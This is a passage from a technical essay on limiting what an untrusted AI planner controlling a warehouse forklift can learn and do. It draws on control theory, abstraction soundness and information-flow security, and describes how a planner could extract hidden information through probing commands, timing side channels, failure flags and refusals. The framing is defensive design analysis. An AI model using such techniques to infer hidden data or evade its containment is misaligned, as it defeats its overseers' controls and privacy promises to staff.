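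Suppose the planner on the ring sees the exact zone but has only four commands: wait, or shift by four, eight or twelve zones. By Ashby's law, at least 16/4 = 4 zones remain possible, or 2 bits. Cutting the command list therefore has the same effect as cutting the percept did. Touchette and Lloyd's bound gives the same answer, because a choice among four commands can't carry more than 2 bits of information, however much the planner knows.

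The simple form of Ashby's law doesn't cover "go to the dock" because that command fails the condition about different outcomes. Touchette and Lloyd replaced Ashby's counting with probabilities and added a term for such commands.

### Why thinking harder adds no information

The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

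Here X is the forklift's zone, Y is the percept, and Z is whatever the planner concludes or commands after seeing it. However well the planner reasons, Z cannot carry more information about the zone than the percept did. If the percept shows only the block, any planner is left with four equally likely zones.

The condition "only through Y" matters because what a planner already knows can make an otherwise uninformative percept informative. Suppose a flag shows whether the forklift is in an odd or an even zone, but software reverses the flag whenever a secret coin toss comes up heads. The flag alone carries no information about the zone, but it carries one bit to a planner that knows how the coin landed. A designer therefore has to count everything the planner already holds, including its training data and anything an earlier copy left for it in the warehouse.

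The bound on entropy also covers only one action. Cao and Feito cover a series of actions. At step k, they count I(X_k; C_k | C_{k−1}, …, C_1), the information the latest action reflects about the state beyond what earlier actions already reflected. If the planner on the ring waits and looks again, it sees the same block, so the second look adds no information.

But the planner doesn't have to wait. Suppose it knows which block the forklift is in and can shift the forklift by any number of zones. It shifts the forklift two zones forward and looks again. If the forklift was in the first half of its block, it is still in that block, and if it was in the second half, it has crossed into the next one. Either way, two possible zones remain. To tell them apart, the planner shifts the forklift one zone forward if it stayed in its block, or one zone back if it crossed, and looks again. The three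 percepts have supplied 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits, and the next command can put the forklift in any zone.

The interface didn't get any wider. The planner experimented by using its commands to make each new percept informative, which titotal's webcam couldn't do. A limit of 2 bits per look is therefore not enough by itself, and the designer also has to limit how many looks the planner gets.

### Keeping the world in one state

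The ring stays as the planner left it. In a real warehouse people move things, so a planner needs a steady flow of information just to keep conditions as they are. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, work out the least it can manage with:

İ ≥ Ṡ_p

The left side is the rate at which information flows from the state of the system to the control actions. The right side is the passive entropy rate, which is how fast uncertainty would start to grow if control stopped. An older result, the data rate theorem, gives the least information needed to stabilise an unstable system. It does not address how precise the control can be, and it gives no useful limit for systems that would settle by themselves. The new bound covers precision and self-settling systems, as well as systems with random disturbances.

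The simplest case is a single bit that flips at random, such as a door that passing staff open if it is closed and close if it is open, about once an hour. To keep the door closed for a fraction q of the time when it flips γ times an hour, the planner needs at least (2q − 1)γ log₂[q/(1 − q)] bits an hour. At one flip an hour, that is 0.49 bits for a door that is closed 70% of the time, 2.5 bits for 90% and 6.5 bits for 99%. The figure grows without limit as q approaches 1.

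The strategy that needs the least information to reach the 70% target makes the mistake of opening a closed door about once in every 2.3 hours that the door is closed. A controller that never made this mistake would need more information to reach 70%. Leighton and colleagues show that the best strategy in such cases imitates the system's own random behaviour run backwards in time.

The bound means that a planner with too little information can't hold the door open all night. But it applies only to steady states, so it doesn't cover the many harms that need to happen only once. Leighton and colleagues leave two other cases to future work: moving a system from one state to another, and reaching a state for the first time.

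The bound also counts information in the actual change to the door. A "close the door" command does nothing when the door is already closed, so the change depends on the door's state even if the planner sends the same command every minute without looking. That information flows through the execution layer. Leighton and colleagues extend their bound to what the controller learns, but only when the change depends only on the controller's own state. This is true of a toggle button but not of "close the door", which has the same problem as the dock.

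### Merging percepts and commands

All these results measure how much a planner knows or removes. Other research examines directly whether the planner can still do a particular job. In *Toward a language-theoretic foundation for planning and filtering*, Saberifar, Ghasemlou and colleagues (2018) were motivated by damaged robots, such as one on a distant planet with debris stuck to a sensor, whose operators want to know which tasks it can still do.

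The world can be modelled as a graph with two alternating kinds of point. The robot chooses an action at one kind and receives an observation from the world at the other. Each arrow is labelled with the set of actions or observations that lead along it. A planning problem is such a graph with some points marked as the goal, and a plan is another such graph with some points marked as places to stop.

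A plan solves the problem if it meets three conditions. First, it tries only available actions and has a response to every observation it might receive. Second, it finishes within some fixed number of steps. Third, it has always reached the goal when it stops. *Every Action Based Sensor* (2020) likewise requires a strategy to guarantee reaching the goal from every possible starting state.

A label map is a rule that replaces each label with one or more new ones. The engineer merges percepts by giving them the same new label, so that zones 1 to 4 all become "block 1". Commands can be merged too: if "shift by one" and "shift by two" both become "shift", the planner can only issue "shift" and find out afterwards how far the forklift went. A map can also replace one percept with several, which is how the paper represents crosstalk in a badly shielded cable.

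The engineer applies the map to the world and to the plans and checks which plans still work. A map is destructive on a set of plans if it breaks all of them, and non-destructive if it breaks none. It is strongly destructive if it breaks every plan that ever solved the problem. To test for this, the engineer applies the map to the world and searches for a new plan, perhaps by working backwards from the goal. If a complete search finds none, the map is strongly destructive.

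Showing that a map breaks no plan is much harder, because there are so many plans and some are bizarre. In one of the paper's examples, a robot in a five-sided building has to reach its charger, and one valid plan takes it around the building three times first. Saberifar and colleagues found a shortcut for proving destruction, meaning that a map breaks every plan. It applies to problems where each event leads to only one next point on the graph. In these problems, a map breaks every plan if it breaks all those in which each point of the plan corresponds to exactly one point of the world, so the engineer can ignore the bizarre ones.

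Suppose the goal on the ring is "stop in zone 1" and any shift is allowed. The plan with three looks still achieves this goal when the 16 zones are merged into four blocks. Merging all 16 into a single percept destroys the goal, because the planner can then never tell when to stop. If the command list includes "go to the dock", however, the goal can be achieved even with a single percept.

In a case study of how far sensor readings can be merged without doing damage, Saberifar and colleagues used a small robot based on a vacuum cleaner, with one sensor for walls and four for drops. Its job was to follow a wall without falling off anything. Its raw readings allow 2⁵⁸ combinations, or up to 58 bits a reading. Reducing each sensor to yes or no left 5 bits, and combining the five answers into one left a single bit, which was still enough for the robot to do the job. Removing that last bit made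 the map destructive, meaning that the robot could no longer do the job.

Finding the greatest possible amount of harmless merging is NP-hard. This means that no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof uses a graph-colouring problem. Each percept is a dot, and a line joins two dots if some situation calls for different responses to them. Percepts joined by a line must keep different labels, so the fewest labels that do no damage is the fewest colours that can fill in the dots without giving both ends of a line the same colour. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete, and Saberifar and colleagues show how to turn any instance of that problem into a question about merging percepts. Even getting reasonably close to the smallest number of labels is hard in general.

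The proof applies to filters, which are programs that turn a history of observations into an output, and not to planning problems. It also concerns the worst case, but ordinary software could probably handle the warehouse planner's 48 percepts easily. *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors* (2020) addresses the broader problem of finding every sensor map that is good enough for a given task.

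### Searching for a plan nobody wants

The same test can show whether a restriction blocks something harmful. The engineer marks the states she wants to prevent as the goal, applies the restriction, and searches for a plan. If the search finds one, the restriction has failed, and the plan shows how a planner could get around it. If a complete search finds no plan, then no plan can guarantee stopping in those states under the restriction.

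With a single percept for all 16 zones, a planner can't deliberately stop the forklift in zone 1. This offers limited protection, because the planner can still be certain of visiting every zone by moving the forklift one zone at a time, 15 times. If someone has spilled solvent in zone 1, driving through once may be enough to cause harm. The engineer therefore has to mark "the forklift has been in zone 1 at some point" as the unwanted goal, which the planner can always achieve.

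Unlike a useful plan, which has to work in every case, a dangerous one may need to succeed only once, even by luck. To guarantee safety, the engineer therefore has to check whether any run could end in an unwanted state. She does this by computing the reachable set. She begins with every state the system might start in, adds every state that a permitted command could lead to from a state already in the set, and repeats this until no new states appear. If the set contains no unwanted state, no sequence of permitted commands can produce one.

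Suppose the forklift starts in zone 3 and the planner can only wait or shift it by four, eight or twelve zones. The reachable set is zones 3, 7, 11 and 15. If a fire exit is in zone 6, the planner can never block it with the forklift, even if the planner sees the whole warehouse and has unlimited time to compute.

That calculation doesn't use percepts. A blind planner might happen to do anything a well-informed one would choose to do, so hiding information never makes the reachable set smaller. Merging commands doesn't make it smaller either, because both outcomes can still happen even though the planner can no longer choose between them. To remove an outcome, the engineer has to delete commands or make the execution layer refuse them. A label map must give every label at least one replacement, so it can't represent a deletion, and she has to remove the arrows from the graph instead.

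Hiding information lowers the planner's chance of guessing correctly. A percept with four possible values can at most quadruple that chance, in this case from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4. This limit is good protection when harm depends on a single guess at something arbitrary, such as a door code, but it is much weaker if the planner can keep trying.

The calculation becomes difficult outside small examples. A hundred labelled pallets in 16 zones have 16¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, a number with 121 digits, even without counting the state of the forklift's battery or the movements of people. Engineers usually have to calculate the reachable set on a simplified model, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well that model matches the real system.

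### Bits don't measure harm

The ring makes it possible to compare three command lists for a forklift that starts in zone 3:

| Commands | Most bits per command | Zones the forklift can reach | Most entropy one command can remove without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, or shift by 4, 8 or 12 | 2 | 4 | 0 bits |
| Wait, or shift by 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 bits |
| Wait, or go to the dock | 1 | 2 | 4 bits |

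Going from the first list to the second halves the capacity of the command channel and quadruples the number of zones the forklift can reach. The third list contains the most powerful command by Touchette and Lloyd's measure, but it can put the forklift in only one new place. If the dock is safe, a cautious designer would choose this list. Entropy measures how precisely a planner can determine the result, regardless of whether the result is good, so the position of a forklift parked permanently across a fire exit has an entropy of zero.

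There is also no general formula for converting bits into performance. Cao and Feito list the search for such formulas among the open problems of their field, and they describe two that researchers had found for one device, which pushes jittering particles in one direction by switching a force on and off. Even for this one device, the value of a bit depends on the goal. With I bits per measurement, the greatest possible gain in power is proportional to I, but the greatest possible gain in the flow of particles is proportional to √I. Cutting the information to a hundredth therefore cuts the greatest possible gain in power to a hundredth, but the greatest possible gain in flow only to a tenth.

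Very small flows of information can also be enough for useful behaviour. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria steer towards food using roughly a hundredth of a bit per second. The warehouse planner's percept can carry up to 5.58 bits per minute, about nine times that rate.

Undeclared channels invalidate these calculations, just as they invalidate the warehouse's bit ceilings. The mutual information in Touchette and Lloyd's bound includes every connection between the planner's choice and the state of the world, intended or not. If the planner can work out the exact zone from how slowly the forklift's computer answers, the theorem still holds, but the mutual information is 4 bits rather than the 2 the designer assumed, and the planner can move the forklift to any zone in one step.

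## When a plan made on a simplified model holds in the real world

Even if a reachable set computed on a simplified model contains nothing harmful, the real forklift could still cause harm unless the model has the right relation to the warehouse. Control theorists and planning researchers have worked out what that relation must be.

### Matching every outcome

Write x for the full state of the world and h(x) for the percept that the abstraction map makes from it. Let R(x, c) be the set of real states that could result once the execution layer has carried out a command c. The model has a corresponding list: M(s, c) is the set of percepts it allows after command c when the current percept is s. For every state x and every permitted command c, the engineer needs:

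h(R(x, c)) ⊆ M(h(x), c)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. Every outcome that the execution layer can produce must therefore appear among the outcomes that the model allows. A pairing of real states with model states that meets this condition is a simulation relation, an idea that the computer scientist Robin Milner defined in 1971. (It has nothing to do with running a computer simulation.)

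Safety carries over because every real run has a matching run in the model. The world starts in state x₀, and the model starts from the matching percept h(x₀). The planner issues a command, and the world moves to some state x₁. By the condition, h(x₁) is on the model's list, so the model could have made the same move. The same reasoning applies to every later command. So if no run of the model reaches a percept the engineer has marked as harmful, no real run does either.

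Avoiding the percepts an engineer has marked as harmful rules out real harm only if every harmful state of the world produces a marked percept. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) explicitly require this in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. The engineer may accept a run of the model only if every real sequence of states that would look the same is also acceptable.

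The argument doesn't depend on why the planner chose its commands, so it covers a hostile planner as well as a stupid one. The argument also holds if the model allows outcomes that never happen, but then there may be no safe plan in the model for a job that the forklift could do safely.

### A person in a free zone

Suppose the percept also shows which zones are free, and the software counts a zone as free if it contains no pallet and no staff phone. A man without a phone is standing in zone 7. The planner sees "zone 7 free" and commands "move a pallet from zone 3 to zone 7". The model lists one outcome, in which the pallet arrives and zone 7 is no longer free.

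If the execution layer ignores people, the forklift hits the man and puts the pallet down. The next percept shows that zone 7 is no longer free, as the model predicted. The real outcome is one the model lists, so the simulation relation holds even though the man is in hospital. The engineer's mistake was not marking every delivery to zone 7 as harmful, which was necessary because a delivery that injures somebody produces the same percept as one that doesn't. She would have had to mark deliveries to the other 15 zones for the same reason, and the forklift could then make no deliveries at all.

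Suppose the execution layer brakes for people. The forklift stops in zone 6 and the percept shows that it has failed. Nobody is hurt, but the model doesn't list this outcome, so the simulation relation no longer holds and the engineer can't rely on anything she proved with it. For example, she may have proved that the forklift never stops in front of the fire exit in zone 6, but it has now stopped there.

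| Execution layer | Outcomes the model lists | Does every real outcome match? | Is the man safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | Delivered | Yes | No |
| Brakes for people | Delivered | No | Yes, but the forklift may stop somewhere the model rules out |
| Brakes for people | Delivered, or stopped on the way | Yes | Yes, if the braking works |

With the corrected list, her search finds the blocked fire exit, and she can forbid the route through zone 6.

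Showing the man to the planner would be of limited help, because the planner gets one percept a minute and a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 84 metres in that time. An accurate model would have to allow for a person entering any zone just after the planner saw it empty, so something that reacts faster than the planner has to do the braking.

### Who picks the detailed action

A single command in the simplified model can require different machine actions in different situations. Control theorists handle this with alternating simulation, which requires each command in the model to have some real action whose every possible result matches an outcome the model allows. It is called alternating because the controller picks an action and then the world, treated as an opponent, picks the result.

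The right action may depend on something the percept hides. Reissig and colleagues illustrate this using a machine with two inputs, 0 and 1. In one real state only input 0 gets the machine out, in another only input 1 does, and both states produce the same percept. The model has a single state with a command that gets the machine out in one step. Alternating simulation holds, because in each real state some input works. But a controller that receives only the percept can't distinguish the two states, so it can't guarantee that the machine gets out in one step.

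An execution layer that sees the full state can choose the correct action for the planner. If the planner's command goes straight to the machine, the engineer needs a stricter condition called feedback refinement. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) defines it in two parts. First, any command that the model permits for a percept must be available in every real state that produces that percept. Second, the same command must lead only to outcomes that the model allows.

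Reissig and colleagues prove that if the relation between machine and model is a feedback refinement, a controller that meets its specification on the model also meets the corresponding specification on the real machine, with nothing added except the abstraction map. Conversely, they prove that if the machine's behaviour stays within the model's for every possible controller, the relation must be a feedback refinement. An engineer who distrusts the planner needs a guarantee for every possible controller, so she can't use a weaker condition when commands go straight to the machine.

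The condition also has to cover faulty sensors. A sensor may report a forklift on the line between zones 7 and 8 as being in either zone, so the planner's command has to be acceptable whichever percept it gets. In an example from Reissig and colleagues, an engineer instead models the sensor error as a random jump of the machine, which the controller then observes correctly. The controller always reaches its goal in this model, but on the real machine it can misread one state as another forever and keep sending the wrong command, so the machine never moves.

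### Some way works, or every way is safe

Suppose zone 3 contains three pallets, one each of flour, tins and solvent, and two routes lead from there to zone 7, which has a heater. The execution layer can carry out "move a pallet from zone 3 to zone 7" in six ways, with three possible results: flour, tins or solvent next to the heater.

Planning researchers call such a command a high-level action. In *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, Wolfe gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key. He wants a planner to be able to tell whether a high-level plan works without first considering the detailed ways of carrying it out.

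The method describes each high-level action by its reachable set, which is all the states in which some way of carrying out the action could end. For a plan with several actions, the planner applies each action in turn to every state in the current set and pools the results. If the final set contains a goal state, some way of carrying out the plan reaches the goal. Exact sets are often too complicated to write down, so the planner uses two approximations. The first includes every reachable state and may include others, while the second includes only reachable states and may miss some. Finding a goal state in the second set proves that the plan can work, and finding none in the first proves that it can't.

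*Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016) adopts this approach from earlier work by Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, who called it angelic. The agent itself will settle the details that the simplified model leaves open, so it can choose them in its own favour. In the usual "demonic" reading, the environment settles them, and the agent has to plan for every possibility.

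If the goal is tins in zone 7, the command passes the angelic test, because the execution layer can pick the tins. But the reachable set also contains solvent next to a heater. The two claims differ in one word:

Useful: *some* way of carrying out the plan reaches the goal.

Safe: *every* way that the execution layer might use avoids harm.

A safety claim must hold for every way the plan could be carried out, so the engineer has to search the large set for harmful states, because the small set may leave some out. She can remove the solvent from the large set by proving that the execution layer never picks it. She also has to check the states along the way, because the end states don't show whether the forklift drove around the canteen queue or through it.

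Many results about abstraction that sound like safety guarantees show only that some way of carrying out the abstract plan works. In *Using Abstraction to Interleave Planning and Execution*, Nourbakhsh calls an abstraction sound if every step in the abstract plan has a detailed plan that achieves it. He tested the idea on Balin, a robot that roamed a university building and sang to professors. Its most detailed model had more than a billion states, and its most abstract had 16. With all four levels of abstraction, planning at the most detailed level took a total of 2.13 seconds during runs of about an hour. Without them, planning took over six hours at the second most detailed level and was impossible at the most detailed one.

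*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves that under a sound abstraction, the planner can work out the details of each step separately, without going back to change an earlier one. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) covers worlds whose responses the agent doesn't control. It shows that if a high-level plan copes with every response, there is a detailed strategy that refines it. These theorems establish that a good way of carrying out the plan exists, but an execution layer that picks at random from the six ways of moving a pallet may still pick the one involving the solvent.

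Even the weaker guarantee, that every abstract solution can be filled in without revising the abstract plan, is hard to get. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang describe it as a strong requirement that real problems don't often meet.

### When the same percept means different things

After the forklift brakes for the man, the execution layer backs it away and resets it. The percept is then the same as before the attempt, with the forklift idle and zone 7 free. A planner that uses only this percept will predict a successful delivery, while one that also uses a record of the last minute will predict another stop. The real states with and without a man in zone 7 produce the same percept, but the same command has different results in them.

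Srivastava and colleagues analyse this problem using the example of a robot that can pick up a block and place it somewhere else. "Place" moves the block only if the robot is holding it. If the model leaves out whether the robot is holding the block, it has to allow "place" to either move the block or leave it where it was. In reality, "pick up, then place" always moves the block. But stepping through the model one action at a time gives two possible results, because the percept after "pick up" doesn't show whether the robot is holding the block.

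They call an abstraction Markovian if working through any sequence of actions one step at a time in the model gives the same result as carrying out the whole sequence in the real world and then simplifying what happened. Otherwise, the right prediction depends on how the system reached its current percept. They prove that an abstraction is not Markovian exactly when the system can reach a group of real states that share a percept and from which one of the outcomes the model lists can't happen. For instance, the robot is always holding the block after "pick up", so "place" can't leave the block where it was, even though the model lists that outcome.

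They also give a way to avoid the problem. The abstraction is Markovian if it keeps every fact that appears in an action's preconditions, meaning the facts that decide whether and how the action works. This rule is demanding for a narrow interface. In the warehouse, it would mean telling the planner about every person, puddle and flat battery that could stop the forklift.

A history-dependent model can still be safe. If it lists both outcomes of "place", it allows everything that really happens, so the simulation relation holds. But no plan in the model is guaranteed to move the block, which gives the modeller a motive to delete the unhelpful outcome. This is how the braking forklift was left out of the warehouse model. She might also label the two outcomes as angelic, meaning that the robot can choose between them. That label is correct for some omitted facts. For example, when Srivastava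 and colleagues drop the facts that distinguish an approach from the left from one from the right, the robot really can choose where its gripper ends up. The label is wrong for the man in zone 7, because the robot can't choose where he stands.

Listing every outcome can also make a model useless. In a 2015 version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot that empties a dishwasher using a model that includes only the position of each dish. The robot may try to grasp a plate when a spatula blocks every path to it. A modeller could add failed grasps to the model's list of outcomes, but she would have to deal with "all possible collections of fragments of dishes scattering all over the kitchen" whenever the arm moves.

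### Limits on lost reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take, have asked how much reward a system loses by planning with an approximate abstraction. They usually describe the world by its states, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

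Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that a system can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Li, Walsh and Littman showed that merging states with equal Q-values for every action loses no reward. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, extended this to states whose Q-values differ by at most ε. If the system plans as well as possible on the merged states and uses that plan in the full world, then:

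lost reward ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 20 out of a possible 100. At ε = 0.005 the bound reaches 100, so it no longer guarantees anything. Applying the bound exactly also requires knowing the best possible behaviour in the full world, which the designer hoped to avoid working out.

Abel and colleagues therefore also give a bound for merging states that have similar rewards and similar chances of leading to other states, which a designer can compare more directly. This bound is much looser because it grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)³. Even if the full warehouse had only 48 states, the bound would be useless at γ = 0.99 unless the merged states agreed to within about one part in a million. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

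A limit on lost reward doesn't limit harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose the planner gets a reward of 1 for each pallet delivered, and hitting somebody doesn't delay the next delivery. "Zone 7 empty" and "man in zone 7" then have identical Q-values, so ε = 0, and the theorem correctly implies that merging them loses no reward. A large penalty for hitting people would separate the Q-values, and a small ε would then rule out merging the two states, but a designer who hadn't thought of people wouldn't include that penalty.

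The bound also limits only the average loss. If an accident ends all future reward, an average loss of 20 out of 100 is compatible with a one-in-five chance of having that accident immediately.

### What the planner can't be asked to preserve

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as any change a plan causes in the real world that isn't explicitly part of the goal. A standard example is a robot that breaks a vase because it was in the way. They list several reasons a person might fail to rule out such an effect. She may not have thought of the vase, she may not know which facts the model contains, or she may expect the planner to infer obvious requirements. The reason most relevant to narrow interfaces is that the model may have no way to represent the vase, so she can't directly make its survival part of the goal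 even if she knows the vase is there.

With a detailed enough model, a planner can avoid damage that nobody mentioned. Klassen and colleagues describe a truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner's only goal is to get the truck to the factory. Their methods can look for a plan that changes as few facts as possible, or one that leaves other agents able to reach as many of their own goals as possible. Cleaning up a few patches of oil lets the animals through. This works because the model includes which squares have oil on them and what oil does to animals.

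The warehouse planner has none of this information. If the forklift leaks oil, a plan that changes the fewest percepts may spread the oil through every zone. The designer could write indirect rules, such as a ban on entering zone 4, but these work only for hazards that stay in one place. Klassen and colleagues recommend models with large vocabularies for this reason, but that conflicts with the aim of telling an untrusted planner as little as possible.

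### Putting the rule in the execution layer

A designer can resolve this conflict by having the execution layer enforce the rule, since that layer already detects the people and the oil. The planner can still issue commands about zones, and the execution layer blocks, delays or changes any command that would break the rule. Klassen and colleagues make the related suggestion that the software monitoring a plan as it runs should track side effects as well as progress towards the goal. When the side effect could be an injury, as with the man in zone 7, tracking has to start before the harm occurs, because recording it afterwards would not protect him.

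This is a good answer to the hidden-person problem, and it explains why a planner that knows nothing about people can still be safe around them. But the engineer has to verify the execution layer by showing that, in every real state and for every permitted command, each action the layer might choose avoids harm and leads to an outcome on the model's list. Reissig and colleagues noted that designing low-level controllers that reliably enforce a high-level plan was an open problem for general nonlinear machines (those whose response isn't simply proportional to the input), and had been solved only for rather restricted types. Their own method avoids such controllers by sending the planner's commands straight to the machine, but then there is no layer in between that could brake for the man.

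The job can be manageable for a single rule. Suppose the forklift travels at 2 metres a second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 1 metre a second every second. It covers 1 metre before it starts to brake and 2 metres while braking, so a sensor that reliably detects people more than 3 metres away is enough if the man stands still. However, if the puddle in zone 4 halves the grip of the tyres, the braking distance doubles and the forklift needs 5 metres to stop, so a proof that assumes dry floors doesn't hold there.

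The calculation about the brakes is also a simplified model, and it left out the puddle just as the planner's model left out the man. Nourbakhsh explicitly assumes that the most detailed model for his robot is "loyal to the real world". A proof about how two models relate can't establish that either one matches the real world, so somebody has to test the forklift on a wet floor.

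## How hidden information reaches the planner

The execution layer reacts to facts that the abstraction map leaves out, and later percepts reflect those reactions. For example, when the forklift brakes for the man in zone 7, the planner's percept changes from "busy" to "failed". No percept describes people, but if forklifts in this warehouse mostly fail because somebody is in the way, the planner can guess that he is there. If the same command succeeds ten minutes later, the planner can guess that he has left.

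This is acceptable to a designer who only wants to keep the forklift from hitting people. It is a bigger problem for one who rents the planner from an outside company and promised the staff that no outsider would know where they were, or who distrusts the planner and meant to keep the information from it.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on his own private data. The operating system can stop the program from opening unauthorized files, but the program may still leak the customer's data to the program's owner. A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike wrong answers, which give the customer evidence for a complaint. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

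Some of the leaks he lists are obvious. The program could remember the data until the program's owner next runs it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It could also encode the data in the customer's bill, which the program's owner has to see. A subtler method uses a file that only one program can open at a time. The leaking program either holds the file open or leaves it closed, and the owner's program learns one bit by trying to open it. Using two more files to keep time, the two programs can transmit a stream of bits. The leaking program could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can read the message from changes in the machine's speed. That channel is noisy, but codes from information theory can get the message through however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero.

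A rented planner resembles Lampson's program, except that it doesn't need to leak data covertly to its operator, who already sees everything the planner receives. The leak to worry about is from the execution layer to the planner. The execution layer isn't designed to leak, but the planner can choose commands whose results depend on the secret.

Lampson's remedies still apply. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, which Drexler's restarts also achieve. Every program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. For channels that have to stay open, such as the bill and the machine's speed, Lampson proposes masking, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into the channel and the operating system enforces that choice, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where masking is too inefficient, the customer can just limit how much the channel carries. Lampson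 thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, so he argued from his list of examples.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that he thought designers could close the file and billing channels with few drawbacks, but that closing the rest would slow systems down unreasonably. Closing a timing channel would require each program to see only a virtual clock that depends on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, since users can sense time from outside the system.

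### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave an exact definition of what it would mean for nothing to get through. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if whatever the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see. To test this, take any history of commands, delete everything the first group did, and run what remains. Write w for the history, p(w) for the history after the deletions, and wᵤ for what user u sees at the end. Then for every history w and every user u in the second group:

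wᵤ = p(w)ᵤ

They apply this to a file F that doesn't exist at the start. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting F don't interfere with u, the system must always report to u that F doesn't exist, even after other users have created it and filled it with data.

For a planner, noninterference means that, whatever commands it issues, it receives the same percepts for every possible value of the hidden information. (If the world is partly random, the percepts must have the same probabilities.)

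If the designer wants this for the man in zone 7, the percept after "move a pallet to zone 7" must be the same whether or not he is there. The execution layer could move the pallet anyway, which would injure him. It could brake and falsely report a delivery, but the planner would then base its plans on the wrong location for the pallet. Or it could wait for him to leave, finish the job, and report every delivery exactly ten minutes after the command. This works if nobody ever stands in the way for too long, but every delivery then takes as long as the slowest one.

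Useful systems rarely meet the definition because the planner often needs the hidden information to do its job. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would complete it whatever the data contained. Sending somebody the top three emails in a mailbox is data independent, because the planner can refer to the emails by a placeholder and other software fills in the text. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data dependent, because the right actions depend on the list. If noninterference holds for the list, the planner receives the same percepts whatever is on it, so its commands can't depend on the list. It can do the job only by handing the decisions to another component that is allowed to read the list.

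The definition also forbids some harmless changes. If a program scrambles a secret message by combining each bit with a fresh random bit, anyone who lacks the random bits learns nothing from the result. But deleting the message changes what that person sees, which breaks noninterference. The Purdue University slides use such a cipher to argue that the definition may be too strong. They also describe a weaker condition, nondeducibility, which requires that whatever the observer sees be compatible with every possible secret. This condition may be too weak, because a cipher satisfies it even if its "random" bit is 0 99% of the time. The scrambled message then matches the original in about 99% of its bits, although the observer can never be certain of any single bit.

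### Explicit secrecy

A more practical approach, called taint tracking, marks secret data and follows the marks as programs copy the data or calculate with it. For example, it can detect when a phone app sends the user's location to an advertiser.

Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, worked out what taint tracking guarantees. Write h for a hidden number and l for a visible one. The instruction "set l to h + 1" is an explicit flow, because it computes the visible number directly from the hidden one. But consider this program:

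If h = 0, set l to 1. Otherwise, set l to 2. Then print l.

Anyone who sees the output learns whether h is 0, even though neither path copies anything from h into l. Each path uses only a constant, 1 or 2. The information leaks through the choice of path, which is called an implicit flow, and taint tracking doesn't catch it.

Explicit secrecy rules out explicit flows and permits implicit ones. For any run of a program, g is the combined effect of the steps carried out, leaving out the decisions that led to them. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run, any two states d₁ and d₂ that look the same to the observer give results g(d₁) and g(d₂) that also look the same. In the example, g is either "set l to 1 and print it" or "set l to 2 and print it". Neither depends on h, so the program passes.

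A program can fail explicit secrecy without leaking anything, so explicit secrecy isn't simply a weaker form of noninterference. Suppose a program prints a secret value h if h is 0, and otherwise prints 0. The output is always 0, so noninterference holds, but the program fails explicit secrecy because one of its paths copies h to the output.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy over noninterference for a language-model planner. They think noninterference would amount to banning any tool call that may write public data after a tool call that may have read secret data. They acknowledge that an observer who sees the order of the tool calls may still infer a limited amount of information, and they leave timing and the length of network packets out of their model. They trust the planner and assume the observer is an outsider who watches what the agent does.

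Explicit secrecy protects less when the planner is the observer. An execution layer that sends the flag "failed" whenever it brakes for somebody satisfies explicit secrecy because the flag is a constant, yet the planner can infer from it that somebody may be there. Schoepe and colleagues note that ignoring implicit flows is particularly risky with malicious code, because the attacker chooses which flows to exploit. Explicit secrecy therefore gives reasonable protection against accidental copying, but much less against a planner that chooses its commands to find something out.

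### Finding a crate from refusals

Suppose a crate of controlled drugs is equally likely to be in any of the 16 zones, and the designer wants to hide its location from the planner. The planner can issue the command "sweep zone i". The execution layer refuses if the crate is in zone i and otherwise sweeps the zone, so the only replies are "refused" and "done".

The planner can find the crate by trying to sweep the zones in order until one sweep doesn't go through. This takes one try if the crate is in zone 1 and 15 tries if it is in zone 15. If the first 15 sweeps all go through, the crate must be in zone 16, so the planner never needs a sixteenth try. The average over the 16 zones is (1 + 2 + … + 15 + 15)/16, or about 8.4 tries.

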